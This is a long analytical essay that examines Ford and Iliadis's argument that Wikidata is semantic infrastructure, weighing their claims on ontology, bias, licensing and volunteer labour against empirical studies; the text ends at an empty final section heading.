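# Heather Ford and Andrew Iliadis on Wikidata as semantic infrastructure

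## What Wikidata is and what Ford and Iliadis argue

Wikidata is a free online database of facts that volunteers edit and that both people and computers can read. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association in the movement behind Wikipedia, launched it on 29 October 2012. Wikipedia, search engines, voice assistants and AI developers all take facts from it. In *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* (2023), the media scholars Heather Ford and Andrew Iliadis argue that Wikidata is much more than a technical project. They say its categories, the unseen work of its volunteers and its permissive licence all affect what people come to accept as true.

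### Origins and size

The idea for Wikidata is seven years older than the website. Lydia Pintscher, who leads work on Wikidata, recalls in Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata celebrates its 10th birthday* that Denny Vrandečić and Markus Krötzsch submitted a paper on making Wikipedia machine-readable to the first Wikimania, the conference of Wikipedia's contributors, in 2005. Wikipedia then held many facts that no program could easily combine. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, gives the example of finding which big cities have a female mayor, when the answer was spread over many Wikipedia articles.

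The other problem was duplication. Each language edition kept its own links from an article to its counterparts in other languages, and its own infoboxes, the summary tables at the top of articles. When Brazil elected a new president, editors in some 300 editions had to make the same correction. With a central store, one editor could make it once, and every edition that used the store would show it.

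Google, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave €1.3 million to start Wikidata. The Allen Institute, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, gave half, according to The Signpost (2015). Vrandečić recalls in *Ten years of Wikidata*, a 2022 post on his site Simia, that other funders withdrew because he insisted on leaving the ontology to the volunteers. An ontology is the system of classes and relationships that determines what kinds of things a database can describe. These funders wanted to have professionals design the ontology, reuse an existing one, or fill the new database from DBpedia, an earlier project that extracted data from Wikipedia.

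On launch day, editors could only create entries, label them in several languages and connect them to Wikipedia articles. As the Wikipedias began to read their language links from Wikidata, they deleted more than 240 million lines of text, which in some languages had been over half of the edition's content. Editing fell steeply in many editions, sometimes by 80%, because bots (programs that edit automatically) had been doing most of the upkeep. Vrandečić adds that human editors could then see each other better and that activity in many languages eventually rose, but he offers no comparison that would separate Wikidata's effect from other causes.

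Wikidata now holds over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikimedia data to high-volume commercial users. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, according to Bluerasberry (2026) in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, so the total may overstate how much general knowledge Wikidata contains. *Wikidata: The Making Of* (Vrandečić, Pintscher and Krötzsch, 2023) puts the number of editors at over 560,000, while Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*, a review of work in 2025, mentions over 24,000 volunteers. The larger figure presumably includes everyone who has ever made an edit, and the smaller one only people who are active now.

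### One statement and two licences

Each thing described in Wikidata has a numbered item, so that the same entry can serve all languages. The writer Douglas Adams is Q42. To record where Adams studied, an editor adds a statement to Q42 consisting of the item (Douglas Adams), a property ("educated at") and a value (St John's College). In database terms, this is a semantic triple of subject, predicate and object.

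An editor can add qualifiers and references to the triple. A qualifier narrows the claim, for example by giving English as the "academic major". A reference gives the claim's source. The St John's College, Cambridge, archive entry *Adams, Douglas Noël (1952-2001) writer* could serve as one, since it records that Adams won an award to read English at the college and took his BA in 1974.

Properties also have numbers, and a value that is a thing usually has its own item. "Douglas Adams is a human" becomes Q42 P31 Q5, where P31 means "instance of" and Q5 means "human". This format suits machines because a program can follow "educated at" from Adams to the college, then search the same property in reverse to list everyone else whose item has that value.

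The founders borrowed a principle from Wikipedia, "verifiability, not truth". As Vrandečić and colleagues describe it, Wikidata relies on outside sources for confirmation, statements can come with references, and conflicting positions can appear together. If two biographies gave different colleges for the same person, Wikidata could hold both. A statement can also appear without any reference.

Wikidata and Wikipedia have different terms for reuse. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. A company may copy that text and even sell it, but it must credit the source and release any adaptation under the same licence. Wikidata uses CC0, a public-domain dedication by which contributors waive their rights as far as the law allows. According to The Signpost, the purpose is to allow the widest possible reuse by third parties. A developer who reprints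 Wikipedia's article on Adams in an app must therefore credit the source, but one who takes the name of the college from Q42 can store it in a private database and never mention Wikidata.

### The argument of the 2023 article

When the article appeared, Ford was an associate professor of communication at the University of Technology Sydney and had recently published a book on Wikipedia and the survival of facts. Iliadis was an assistant professor of media studies at Temple University, and his recent book was about the technologies that deliver facts through search engines and assistants. Their 13-page article was published in the September 2023 issue of *Social Media + Society*, a special issue they edited. The study is conceptual and involved no interviews or new dataset. Ford and Iliadis read Wikidata's own pages, looked up some of its top-level classes and otherwise built on other people's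 research. Computer scientists had already written a good deal about Wikidata but media scholars very little, and the article is mainly meant to give media scholars a way of thinking about it.

Ford and Iliadis start by defining a fact as a truth claim that is autonomous (it makes sense on its own), short (usually a subject, an object and a qualifier) and specific (it belongs to a particular area of knowledge). The statement about Adams and St John's qualifies, but so would the false statement that he studied at Oxford, because the definition concerns a claim's form, not its truth. This suits their purpose, since they want to know how a claim comes to circulate as a fact, which would be hard to do if only true claims counted.

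Ford and Iliadis use "semantic infrastructure" to mean web data that people have formally organised and labelled as facts under some classification system, along with the tools that go with it. Besides Wikidata, the term covers companies' private fact databases and shared vocabularies such as Schema.org, which website owners use to mark up facts on their own pages so that search engines can pick them out. Unlike Schema.org, Wikidata stores the facts themselves.

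Calling Wikidata infrastructure needs some justification, since the word usually refers to things like sewers and power lines. Ford and Iliadis rely on two earlier definitions. In 2010, Geoffrey Bowker and colleagues wrote of "information infrastructure", the digital facilities and services that distribute knowledge and practice. They were mainly concerned with scientific work, and their examples included data repositories and help desks. Wikidata fits this definition because biologists and COVID-19 researchers have built on it. In 2019, Jean-Christophe Plantin and Aswin Punathambekar wrote of "media infrastructures", which sustain communication networks. Outsiders can program these systems, which lead to uses nobody planned and depend on their users' participation. Wikidata also fits this definition, because anyone can write tools for it, Google and others put its facts to uses of their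 own, and volunteers supply the content. Ford and Iliadis conclude that Wikidata lies between the two types and is distinctive because it produces facts in a form that machines can pass on.

They also count scale, openness and long-term sustainability among its infrastructural traits. The record on sustainability since 2023 is poor. Bluerasberry, who works on Wikidata at the University of Virginia and declares an interest in its growth, reports that Wikidata's query service has run for a decade on software called Blazegraph. Amazon hired Blazegraph's developers, and the software has had no major update since 2015. Bluerasberry says Wikidata turned away new projects for ten years because it lacked capacity. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation moved the data on scholarly articles into a separate query service to put off a crash, and it plans to replace the engine by summer 2027. It did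 not split the database that volunteers edit. Ford and Iliadis do call Wikidata fragile, but their concern is that platforms use its facts without credit. Their article does not consider the risk that a platform company will hire the developers of software Wikidata depends on.

Ford and Iliadis then make their most ambitious claim, that Wikidata is the main means by which Wikipedia itself became infrastructure. Wikipedia had the scale and the public purpose from early on, they say, but its contents were prose. Wikidata turned part of that prose into data that other companies could pull straight into their products. Wikipedia's dependence on Wikidata is well supported. Vrandečić says that Wikidata plays a part almost every time Wikipedia serves one of its 24 billion monthly page views. It is harder to accept that Wikidata was the main way Wikipedia's data reached other companies. DBpedia and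 Freebase, a database that Google later bought, had been turning Wikipedia into data since 2007. By the time Wikidata was becoming established, Google's knowledge graph (its own network of entities and their relationships), IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha were already using Wikipedia data that came from such projects or from custom extraction. Ford and Iliadis know about DBpedia and answer that Wikidata differs because anyone can edit it and because it stores the data centrally. Those differences may well explain why Wikidata grew more important, but to show that it became the *main* channel, they would have to compare how much data each channel carried, which they do not attempt.

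The article then discusses two themes. Knowledge representation concerns who and what the database describes, and in which terms. This includes contested categories such as "greatness" and "bad", which sit near the top of the ontology. Data labor is the work of modelling, entering, checking and maintaining the data, much of which the people who benefit don't see. Both themes come from the study of older infrastructures, where scholars had found that classification systems have social consequences and that maintenance workers get little recognition.

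Ford and Iliadis repeatedly call Wikidata's effects on representation and labor "contingent", meaning that these effects would be different under other arrangements. The effects on representation depend on the design of the ontology, how people can take part, and the habits of collecting and curating data. The effects on labor depend on the licence, the position of large companies downstream, and the way machine-learning systems blend facts from many sources. Under a licence like Wikipedia's, for instance, a company that built on the data would at least have had to consider how to credit it.

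The history of the project supports this better than the article itself does, because at two points people chose between real alternatives. The original plan was to add machine-readable data to each Wikipedia separately. Vrandečić names Erik Möller, then at the Wikimedia Foundation, as the driving force behind the change to a single Wikidata for all languages. The single store worries Ford and Iliadis because editors who can argue a point in their own language's Wikipedia may be unable to do so in a central forum that works in English. The other option not taken was to use professional ontologists, as some funders wanted.

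### The founders' version

A few months before the article came out, Vrandečić and two other Wikidata architects published their own history of the project, which gives the figure of 560,000 editors. They reviewed what the project had accomplished, what it had given up on and what was left to do. Ford and Iliadis take issue with two passages. In one, Vrandečić and colleagues recall early "fears and fantasies" that Wikidata would automate the writing of articles, force the language editions into uniformity and strip out nuance and cultural context, and they treat these worries as largely past. In the other, they credit Google with "a lasting positive impact on the interest into Wikidata". Ford and Iliadis reply that the founders gloss over the effect on Wikipedia and that nobody has yet investigated these claims.

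This reply is a fair request for evidence, but it does not show that the founders are wrong. The sentence about Google, at least as Ford and Iliadis quote it, is also narrower than a general endorsement, because Google could have raised interest in Wikidata and still harmed Wikipedia or its readers. On uniformity, the two sides are partly talking about different things. The founders had planned to let editors store queries in Wikidata and show the results in Wikipedia. They regret that this never happened, because it would have pushed the data towards a more uniform structure. For an engineer, uniform structure means that a query returns complete results. Ford and Iliadis fear uniform descriptions, such as a single account of Tibet when the language editions draw the line between the region and the political unit in different places. But a program can only compare things that people have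 described in the same way, so it is doubtful that Wikidata could have much uniform structure without some uniform description.

The founders are less complacent than the reply suggests. Vrandečić and colleagues write that the intention behind modelling patterns and individual statements often remains "informal, vague, and ambiguous", and they endorse Krötzsch's view that no single fixed model could be enough for every use and perspective. They thus concede much of the critique of the ontology. The remedy they seek is a better formal language in which editors could declare what they mean, but this would not settle Ford and Iliadis's question of who gets to decide the meaning.

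### What a conceptual argument can carry

Some of Ford and Iliadis's claims can be settled by reasoning from documents. A reader can compare Wikidata with a given definition of infrastructure to decide whether it qualifies, see from CC0's terms that it allows reuse without credit, and see from a triple's format that it leaves out the story around a fact. Researchers can also use this kind of argument to raise a question that nobody in their field had been asking, which is probably the article's main contribution to media studies.

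The licence allows Google to show a fact from Wikidata without naming the source, but we would need observation and experiment to learn how often Google does so, and whether readers then find the fact harder to check or merely do not care. Similarly, we can deduce that volunteer editors have no automatic way of learning where a statement ends up, but somebody has to ask them to find out whether this bothers them.

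Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, show one way to examine the data more closely. They too study Wikidata as infrastructure and draw on much the same theory, but they work in the digital humanities and began with a practical problem. Their project, Beyond Notability, uses archival sources to record women's work in British archaeology, history and heritage between 1870 and 1950. The team built a separate database, borrowing some of Wikidata's properties and changing or replacing others. They learned something about Wikidata's model from each place where it did not suit the archive.

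Wikidata's "employer" and "position held" properties don't suit many of the women in the archive well, because they worked unpaid, occasionally or in honorary posts. "Employer" appears on over 1.9 million items, roughly a fifth of Wikidata's entries for people. "Position held" has about 820,000 uses, most of them for public offices such as bishop or mayor. For the maritime archaeologist Joan du Plat Taylor, Wikidata gives an occupation and two employers with dates. Beyond Notability instead records that she was Assistant Curator at the Cyprus Museum and a librarian at the Institute of Archaeology, and that she lectured on her Cyprus work in 1948.

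Wikidata records only the number of children a person had, without dates, unless a child is notable enough to have their own item. Baker and Mahal point out that researchers therefore can't see when a woman had children relative to her degree, marriage and jobs, in a period when employers often expected mothers to leave their jobs.

This is stronger evidence than a general statement that classification has consequences, because the reader can see how a different model describes the same life. But the sample is small and deliberately chosen, and a specialist archive is a demanding standard for a general database. Baker and Mahal themselves say that Wikidata neither could nor should hold that level of detail, and a volunteer can enter how many children someone had much faster than they can trace each child's date of birth.

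## What the database's contents and categories show

Ford and Iliadis's claims about knowledge representation are easier to test than most of their argument, because anyone can query Wikidata and count its contents.

### How facts change shape on the way in

A fact can enter Wikidata only as an item, a property and a value. Ford and Iliadis give the example of "everyday life" (Q1129653). Editors have made it a subclass of "human condition", an instance of "habit", part of "personal life" and the same as "daily routine", and given it the quality "diurnal". Each statement is defensible, but a reader would learn very little about everyday life from all five. A Wikipedia article can cover history, examples and scholars' disagreements, which Wikidata can include only if somebody can break them up into more statements.

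Disputes about how to divide the world into items are especially hard to record. English Wikipedia has one article on Tibet, the geographic region, and another on the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit. Other language editions divide the subject differently, yet Wikidata has to connect them all. As Ford and Iliadis point out, a link between articles in two languages helps readers navigate but also amounts to a claim that the articles are about the same thing. If an edition covers the region and the political unit in a single article, editors must choose which item to attach it to, because an article can belong to only one. Readers of that edition then lose the direct link to the other English article.

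Ford and Iliadis don't say how often this happens. Editors report such mismatches on a page called Interwiki conflicts. In *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues counted 3,090 discussions on that page up to November 2021. That is few for a database of about 100 million items, but the count includes duplicates as well as differences of concept, and it leaves out mismatches that nobody noticed.

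### The terms near the top

Many ontologies cover a single field, such as finance. An upper-level ontology provides the general classes that every field needs, such as object or quality, so that programs can combine data from different fields. Ford and Iliadis name three widely used ones. Biologists and intelligence analysts use Basic Formal Ontology, which is now an international standard. DOLCE models common-sense views of reality, and SUMO links to the WordNet dictionary. Wikidata has its own upper level, with "entity" at the root. The volunteers who maintain it say they want to make it work with the other three and build consensus about its main branches.

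Ford and Iliadis read this as an ambition to be the "ultimate" ontology, and suggest that Wikidata may already have won through wide adoption. The stated aims seem more modest to me, since a system can translate between others without ranking above them. The adoption they point to is also mainly by Wikipedia. A company can take the name of Douglas Adams's college from Wikidata without using any of the classes near the top of the ontology.

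Ford and Iliadis list six terms from the top two levels under "entity" that they consider subjective or at least contestable: meaning, hypothetical entity, pricelessness, greatness, acceptability and bad. They ask what would qualify something to be connected to "greatness" or "bad", and object that most people who receive Wikidata's facts never see these definitions.

"Bad" is the most striking of the six but probably the weakest example. Wikidata describes it as an "item with negative value to the consumer", which looks very much like the economist's term for the opposite of a good, something people would pay to be rid of. When a household pays a waste collector, the rubbish and the money go in the same direction, so the rubbish has a negative price. On this reading, the class isn't a moral judgment. It is still somewhat subjective, because one person's waste can be another's raw material,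 but economists know this and define a bad relative to whoever has it. The example therefore supports only a complaint about labelling, since an editor who sees just the word "bad" could easily misunderstand it.

"Greatness" is a stronger example. Having an item for greatness doesn't commit Wikidata to calling anyone great, and Wikidata needs one to connect Wikipedia's articles on the subject. But the item's description, which defines greatness as a state of superiority, nearly repeats the first sentence of Wikipedia's article *Greatness*. The description that Ford and Iliadis quote omits the article's later caveat that the word's use depends on "the perspective and subjective judgements of those who apply them". They warn about this kind of loss.

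### A map of the upper ontology

In *Wikidata's Worldview*, Iliadis and Gonzalez (2025) later mapped the upper ontology instead of picking terms from it. They presented the paper at the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Brazil in October 2025, and the association published it in January 2026. They used SPARQL, a query language for databases of triples, to extract classes and the links between them. They then used network software to draw the result and find "communities", groups of classes that have more links with each other than with the rest.

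The software found eighteen main communities. Some have very abstract names, such as Entity, Part, Copy and Unknown. Two others are Foundational Model of Anatomy, the name of a medical ontology, and Continuant, Basic Formal Ontology's term for things that persist through time. These categories look more like pieces of several worldviews, which editors brought in from elsewhere and never fully reconciled, than the single worldview the paper's title suggests.

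Iliadis and Gonzalez also found overlapping categories and two separate entities for justice. They see the two entities as a conflict in how Wikidata represents one concept, but they don't describe how the entities differ. One might be an accidental duplicate, which would be a maintenance problem, or editors might have wanted to separate justice as a virtue from justice as an institution, which would be reasonable.

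Iliadis and Gonzalez found items ranging from environmental dangers to fictional characters under "Bad". The dangers belong there, since pollution is a textbook economic bad, but the characters are harder to explain. An editor may have taken "bad" in its everyday sense, or a chain of subclass links, each plausible on its own, may have produced an absurd classification. Iliadis and Gonzalez attribute the loose definitions to editors' sociocultural biases, but confusion over a one-word label would have the same effect.

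Ford and Iliadis make two more direct claims of bias. They say that "notable work" is primarily associated with Western literature and so excludes underrepresented cultures, and that job titles are tied to particular genders or races. They give no figures for either claim and call their findings preliminary. The word "excludes", at least, is too strong. Maari Zwick-Maitreyi unintentionally gives a counterexample in *Wikidata: why we contribute to the robot epistemology*, a 2023 essay for the campaign Whose Knowledge?. The essay explains Wikidata using the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, for whom Wikidata lists *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* under "notable work". One novelist doesn't disprove a general bias toward Western literature. To measure that bias, researchers would have to take comparable writers from different regions and count how many have a "notable work" listed.

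### Who gets an entry, and how full it is

Ahmed and Poulter (2021), in *Representation of Non-Western Cultural Knowledge on Wikipedia*, compared coverage of Western and non-Western visual art. They listed 100 artists and 100 artworks from each group, covering roughly the last thousand years. "Western" meant Europe (including Russia), North America and Australasia, excluding their indigenous cultures. They then wrote programs to measure how much Wikipedia, Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons held on each artist and artwork.

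Wikidata had just under four times as many statements about the Western artists as about the non-Western ones, and nine times as many about the Western artworks. Nearly all the artists had an item (100 Western and 99 non-Western). All 100 Western artworks had one too, but only 34 of the non-Western artworks did. These missing items explain much of the ninefold gap, because the Western set would have had about three times as many statements even if every existing item had held the same number. The remaining factor of three arose because the non-Western works with items had fewer statements each.

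Ford and Iliadis cite the two multiples as evidence that Wikidata follows Wikipedia in its "Western, male biases". Ahmed and Poulter did not study gender, so their figures support only the claim of Western bias. Ahmed and Poulter also found that Wikidata was much less skewed than Wikipedia, which Ford and Iliadis do not mention. Across all its languages, Wikipedia had a little over seven times as much text on the Western artists and eighteen times as much on the Western artworks.

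Part of the reason may be the rigid format that Ford and Iliadis criticise. Wikidata has a limited number of properties that apply to a painter, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can keep writing about Leonardo da Vinci in many languages. Leonardo had almost fifteen times as much Wikipedia text as the Chinese painter and poet Su Shi, but only about three times as many Wikidata statements (376 against 120). So a smaller gap in statements doesn't necessarily mean Wikidata's editors are more even-handed.

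The exact multiples depend heavily on how Ahmed and Poulter built the lists. They took 78 of the 100 Western artists from English Wikipedia's list of vital articles, and topics that Wikipedians consider vital are likely to have good coverage already. Only three non-Western artists were on that list, so Ahmed and Poulter had to combine other lists, magazine rankings, national honours and experts' advice. One of the three was Hokusai, who isn't among their 100 non-Western artists, although his *Great Wave* is among the artworks. Including him would have narrowed the gap a little. Ahmed and Poulter call the lists indicative, not definitive, and I trust the direction of the result much more than the exact multiples of four and nine.

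Researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone in the database who meets a simple condition. In *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production*, Ma and Zhang (2023) extracted every human whose item listed German or Vietnamese citizenship in a July 2023 copy of Wikidata. The two countries have populations of similar size, but the database had 290,750 Germans and 4,744 Vietnamese, a ratio of about 61 to 1. They also compared the average item in each group, using up to 500 of its latest edits.

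| Average per person | Germany | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with a label | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| Statements | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| Links to Wikipedia and its sister sites | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Edits by humans | 37.6 | 28.3 |
| Edits by bots | 36.3 | 16.0 |

The huge difference between Germans and Vietnamese people is in who gets a Wikidata item at all. Among those who have one, the gap is fairly modest, with 1.6 times as many statements for Germans. Bot edits were also skewed further towards the German items than human edits were. Ma and Zhang suggest three causes, which they describe as preliminary assumptions: the smaller Vietnamese Wikipedia, the shortage of Vietnamese-speaking editors (90 Wikidata editors declared proficiency in Vietnamese, against 3,419 in German), and where bot operators direct their efforts.

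Their own figures suggest that the sizes of the two Wikipedias can't fully explain the gap. Vietnamese Wikipedia had about 45% as many articles as the German edition, but Wikidata had only one sixty-first as many Vietnamese citizens as German ones. Imports from outside catalogues seem a more likely explanation. They would also explain why Germans have slightly fewer links to Wikipedia on average, since a bot can create an item for someone who has no article in any language. However, the comparison covers only one pair of countries and omits people whose citizenship isn't recorded. It also can't separate the effect of Wikidata's own practices from that of the greater supply of machine-readable records about Germans.

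### How Wikidata records gender

The history of Wikidata's gender data shows how a category and the methods for filling it can both go wrong. In *Do you care about my gender?*, Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024) studied ten years of that history by examining the classes and properties, the data, and the editors' discussions. The study was for the Wikidata Gender Diversity project, and a Wikimedia research fund supported the project.

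They report that the community began with a narrow binary view of gender, which some of its most influential users promoted. They found no explicit intention to exclude anyone. Editors wanted to add as much data as possible quickly, so they used bots and other automated tools, drew on unreliable sources and sometimes inferred a person's gender from their name. Over the decade, editors assigned a gender to more than nine million people in Wikidata. A wrong value may misstate something sensitive, particularly for trans and non-binary people, and it can spread to any product that reuses the data.

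Criticism within the community later grew. Editors widened the model to allow more identities, changed some policies and began to review the existing data. Metilli and colleagues describe this process as slow and difficult, and it was still going on in 2024. They have built a public dashboard of the current data and a timeline of the changes. They say that the mass additions caused significant errors, but in their conference abstract they don't estimate how many there were or how many of them have since been corrected. The abstract does show that editors can change a category after years of use, though this doesn't correct the millions of values already entered under the old one.

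The errors also make bias harder to measure. Zwick-Maitreyi reports that only 22% of Wikidata's content is about women, presumably meaning 22% of entries about people. Anyone calculating such a share from Wikidata has to rely on the same gender statements. Mistakes are unlikely to account for a gap that large, but a few hundred wrong values could substantially change the figures for small groups.

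### When statements conflict

Wikidata's designers anticipated some of this criticism by letting conflicting statements stand side by side, so no language edition could impose its version on the others. According to Wikidata's glossary, a claim can also have "no value" or "unknown value" instead of an ordinary value, and editors can rank statements.

Ford and Iliadis know about this feature and have two answers. The first is that editors make the more basic decisions in the ontology, where they settle which relationships exist and what the classes mean. Two editors can disagree about which country an island belongs to, but both have to use a property that assumes it belongs to one. The second is that whoever reuses the data chooses which statements to show. Wikidata may hold five statements, but a search engine giving a quick answer will show one, and Ford and Iliadis say that statements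 in languages like English dominate because platforms select them.

The first answer is persuasive, although they go too far in saying that there is "no way to exist outside" the ontology's definitions. Editors can change class links, as they did for gender, and anyone can propose a new property, though removing one is harder. Koutsiana and her co-authors studied the forums where editors propose properties, request their deletion and debate policy. They found that the community decides to create properties much faster than it decides to delete them, and that 62% of the controversial discussions they examined closed without consensus. If an unsettled dispute usually leaves things as they are, whoever models a subject first has a considerable advantage.

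The second answer needs evidence that Ford and Iliadis don't provide. It also confuses Wikidata's statements with the labels people read. A statement such as Q42 P31 Q5 isn't in any language and is the same for everyone, but labels are written in particular languages, and English can dominate them. A speaker at WikidataCon's *Wikidata and languages* (2019) reported that most items had labels in only two languages. But a missing Estonian label is a different problem from a search engine choosing one side of a dispute. To show that a search engine does this, researchers would have to compare conflicting statements with what it displays.

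### The language of discussion

The worry about a central forum that works in English dates to April 2012, some months before Wikidata launched, when Mark Graham, a geographer of the internet, raised it in *The Atlantic*. He cited the Estonian and Russian Wikipedia articles on a disputed bronze statue in Tallinn, and the Arabic and Hebrew articles on Hezbollah, as examples of how far language communities can differ when each has its own space.

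Ford and Iliadis repeat the point, writing that talk pages are only available in English, but this is wrong about Wikidata now. Koutsiana, Reklos and colleagues (2024), in *Talking Wikidata*, collected all the discussions up to February 2023 and had trouble extracting usernames because the pages' layout varied across languages. So editors do write in other languages. Only a count by language could show how much of the discussion is in English and whether a proposal in Vietnamese would be considered. Graham's worry may well be right in practice, even though no rule requires English.

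Most Wikidata items have no discussion in any language. In the data that Koutsiana and colleagues cite in their 2023 study, only 0.02% of items had a talk page, compared with 27% of Wikipedia articles. The arguments that matter for the ontology take place in the central forums, where about a third of the arguments in controversial discussions relied on similar cases, policies or established practice. A newcomer therefore needs to know the precedents as well as the language. Estonian and Russian editors can still give the Tallinn statue different one-line descriptions, because Wikidata stores descriptions separately for each language, but they have to share the item's statements.

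### Contributing anyway

Whose Knowledge? campaigns for communities that the internet represents poorly, and Zwick-Maitreyi accepts most of the case against Wikidata. The essay argues that biases pass between Wikipedia and Wikidata in both directions, that rules about notability and reliable sources force other kinds of knowledge into Western forms, and that large companies profit from the result. Zwick-Maitreyi nevertheless contributes to Wikidata. If marginalised communities stay away, their histories remain missing from a source that others will use anyway, but taking part means giving scarce free time to a project that helps those companies. Zwick-Maitreyi doesn't resolve this dilemma but does identify a practical benefit. Tutuola had Wikipedia articles in Yoruba, English and Spanish but none in Hindi, and a program could use his Wikidata entry to draft one.

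Welsh Wikipedia's small community already generates articles in bulk from templates and Wikidata's facts. When Ahmed and Poulter added up coverage of the Arabic and Persian artists and artworks on their lists, Welsh came third among all languages, behind Persian and English and well ahead of Arabic. They concede that such articles lack the nuance of human writing. The method also works only for subjects that already have a Wikidata entry, and two-thirds of the non-Western artworks on their list had none.

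## What interviews and edit histories show about volunteer work

Before anyone can record a tapestry in Wikidata, someone has to decide which facts about a tapestry the database should hold. Ford and Iliadis count this as data labor. They claim that Wikidata has created kinds of work that Wikipedia didn't need, and that much of this work is invisible.

The claim about new work is plausible because a Wikidata editor who changes the rules for a property affects every item that uses it, whereas a Wikipedia editor can reorganise one article without affecting others. Bots do much of the data entry, but people still have to design the model and check that the bots' values fit it.

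The claim about invisibility covers several problems. The public doesn't see the volunteers behind an answer that a phone reads out. Wikipedia's editors can miss a change in Wikidata that alters an article they look after. Volunteers often can't see how their work is used. These problems need different remedies, since a credit line would tell the public about the volunteers but wouldn't alert a Wikipedia editor to a changed infobox.

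Volunteers' work is quite visible within Wikidata because every item has a public edit history, but the public loses sight of that work when another product shows only the fact. In the podcast interview *Wikipedia, The Last Bastion of Truth Online with Heather Ford*, from Reimagining the Internet, Ford gives the example of the warning that Wikipedia puts on articles about breaking news. A platform that extracts a fact from such an article leaves out the warning and any sign that people are still arguing about the fact.

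### The genre of *Night*

Ford's 2022 book contains the main example of a change that a Wikipedia editor couldn't trace. It involves the English Wikipedia article on *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about his time in concentration camps with his father. Scholars disagree about the book's genre, and Holocaust deniers call it a novel to suggest that Wiesel made it up. SarahSV, an editor of the article, therefore left the genre out of the infobox.

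SarahSV later noticed that the infobox said "autobiographical novel". A bot had copied this genre from Italian Wikipedia into Wikidata, and the genre had then filled the gap in the English infobox. She couldn't work out how to remove it. She also couldn't easily see when it had first appeared, because it showed up even in old versions of the article.

That last detail suggests that the infobox was fetching the genre from Wikidata whenever someone opened the page. An old version would then show the old text with current data, and the article's own history would contain no edit for her to find or undo. Other Wikipedia editors complained that changes in Wikidata didn't automatically appear on their watchlists, which they use to follow articles.

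A blank field can mean that nobody has looked up the answer, that nobody knows it, or that editors have discussed the question and decided not to answer. A program can't tell these apart unless someone has recorded the reason. Wikidata's "unknown value" and "no value" don't quite fit *Night*, whose genre is disputed. Editors could enter several genres with a source for each, but one of them would be "novel", the word SarahSV was trying to keep out of the infobox.

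The infobox's design probably mattered as much as the bot that Ford and Iliadis blame. The bot imported a contested claim, and the infobox filled empty fields with Wikidata's values. English Wikipedia's editors could have designed it to leave those fields blank.

One case can show that automation can overturn a careful decision without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens or how long editors usually need to fix it. Other editors were frustrated too, not just SarahSV. Wikipedia's *Wikidata/2018 Infobox RfC* (2018), a poll of the English edition's editors, began because some of them were converting infoboxes to use Wikidata while others were removing it.

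### Architects and Masons

The best evidence about Wikidata's own contributors comes from Zhang, Houtti and colleagues (2022), in *Working for the Invisible Machines or Pumping Information into an Empty Void?* They interviewed 15 editors for about 50 minutes each, and found most of them by searching statistics for very active editors. They asked what the editors worked on, why they did it and who they thought used the results. They then did an inductive thematic analysis, labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into themes without starting from a fixed list.

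They describe two types of editor. Architects design the data model by proposing properties and working out how others should use them. They like difficult problems and discussion, and usually stay within a field they know well. Masons enter data within that model. They prefer simple tasks they can do alone, on whatever subject interests them.

One Architect, a retired woman with a large library on subjects such as clothing and textiles, spent a long time working out what Wikidata should record about tapestries. Another Architect proposes removing properties such as "aunt" and "uncle", which can mean different things in different cultures. He shares Ford and Iliadis's concern about the ontology and can act on it. One Mason adds facts about podcast guests and does some of his editing in front of the television.

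Two of the researchers sorted the participants independently and disagreed about two. They settled on 11 Architects and four Masons, but the types are loose. Zhang and colleagues say that Masons especially value small, well-defined tasks, and illustrate this with an editor who found Wikipedia's blank page intimidating, but their table lists that editor as an Architect.

They also doubt that Masons become Architects with experience, because they saw no sign that the Architects had started with simple tasks. However, nine of the 11 Architects had been on Wikidata for over three years, while none of the four Masons had, and two of the Masons had joined within the previous three months. We would expect this pattern if people did move from one role to the other, although four Masons are too few to be sure. If people do move, then some of the Masons are beginners who are still learning, and the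 division between those who design Wikidata and those who fill it in is less fixed.

### Not knowing who uses the data

Eleven of the 15 participants had no concrete idea who used their contributions or how. This group included at least one Mason, so it was not identical to the group of 11 Architects. Participants hoped they were helping researchers, librarians or readers of other languages, though an archaeologist said he might have no audience at all.

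The main cause is technical. Wikidata's query service is slow, which gives developers of serious tools good reason to download a copy of the data and search that. The Wikimedia Foundation can't count those searches, so it can't tell editors about them. A licence that required credit would help only a little, because even if every search engine named Wikidata beside its facts, the woman who modelled tapestries still wouldn't know whether anyone had looked one up.

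Ford and Iliadis say that Wikidata's editors differ from Wikipedia's in this respect. Zhang and colleagues didn't interview a comparison group of Wikipedia editors, and only contrast Wikidata's editors with what they would expect of Wikipedia's. Their expectation is reasonable, since Wikipedia publishes page views and most of its editors probably know people who read it. But Zhang and colleagues also cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors focus more on topics that interest them than on the most widely read ones, so better figures might do little to change what volunteers work on.

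Some participants didn't mind knowing little about how their data was used. The retired Architect said that she was mostly editing for herself, and a newcomer found it "beautiful" that he didn't yet understand how people would use his work. But a biologist said that if he were "pumping the information into an empty void", he might as well fill in a spreadsheet on his own computer. He still contributed without knowing the uses in detail, so a general belief that the data was useful seems to have been enough for him.

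Zhang and colleagues conclude only that not knowing may demotivate some editors. Their sample could easily understate the problem, because most participants were experienced and still active, and people who had quit because they couldn't see the point weren't interviewed. They found no consistent difference between the two types of editor, but they interviewed too few Masons to show much about whether people who mainly enter data feel differently.

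They suggest showing editors how often Wikipedia readers see a given property, and inviting outside developers to register and report their use. This could backfire because some volunteers might be unhappy to learn they were helping a large company.

### The realienation argument

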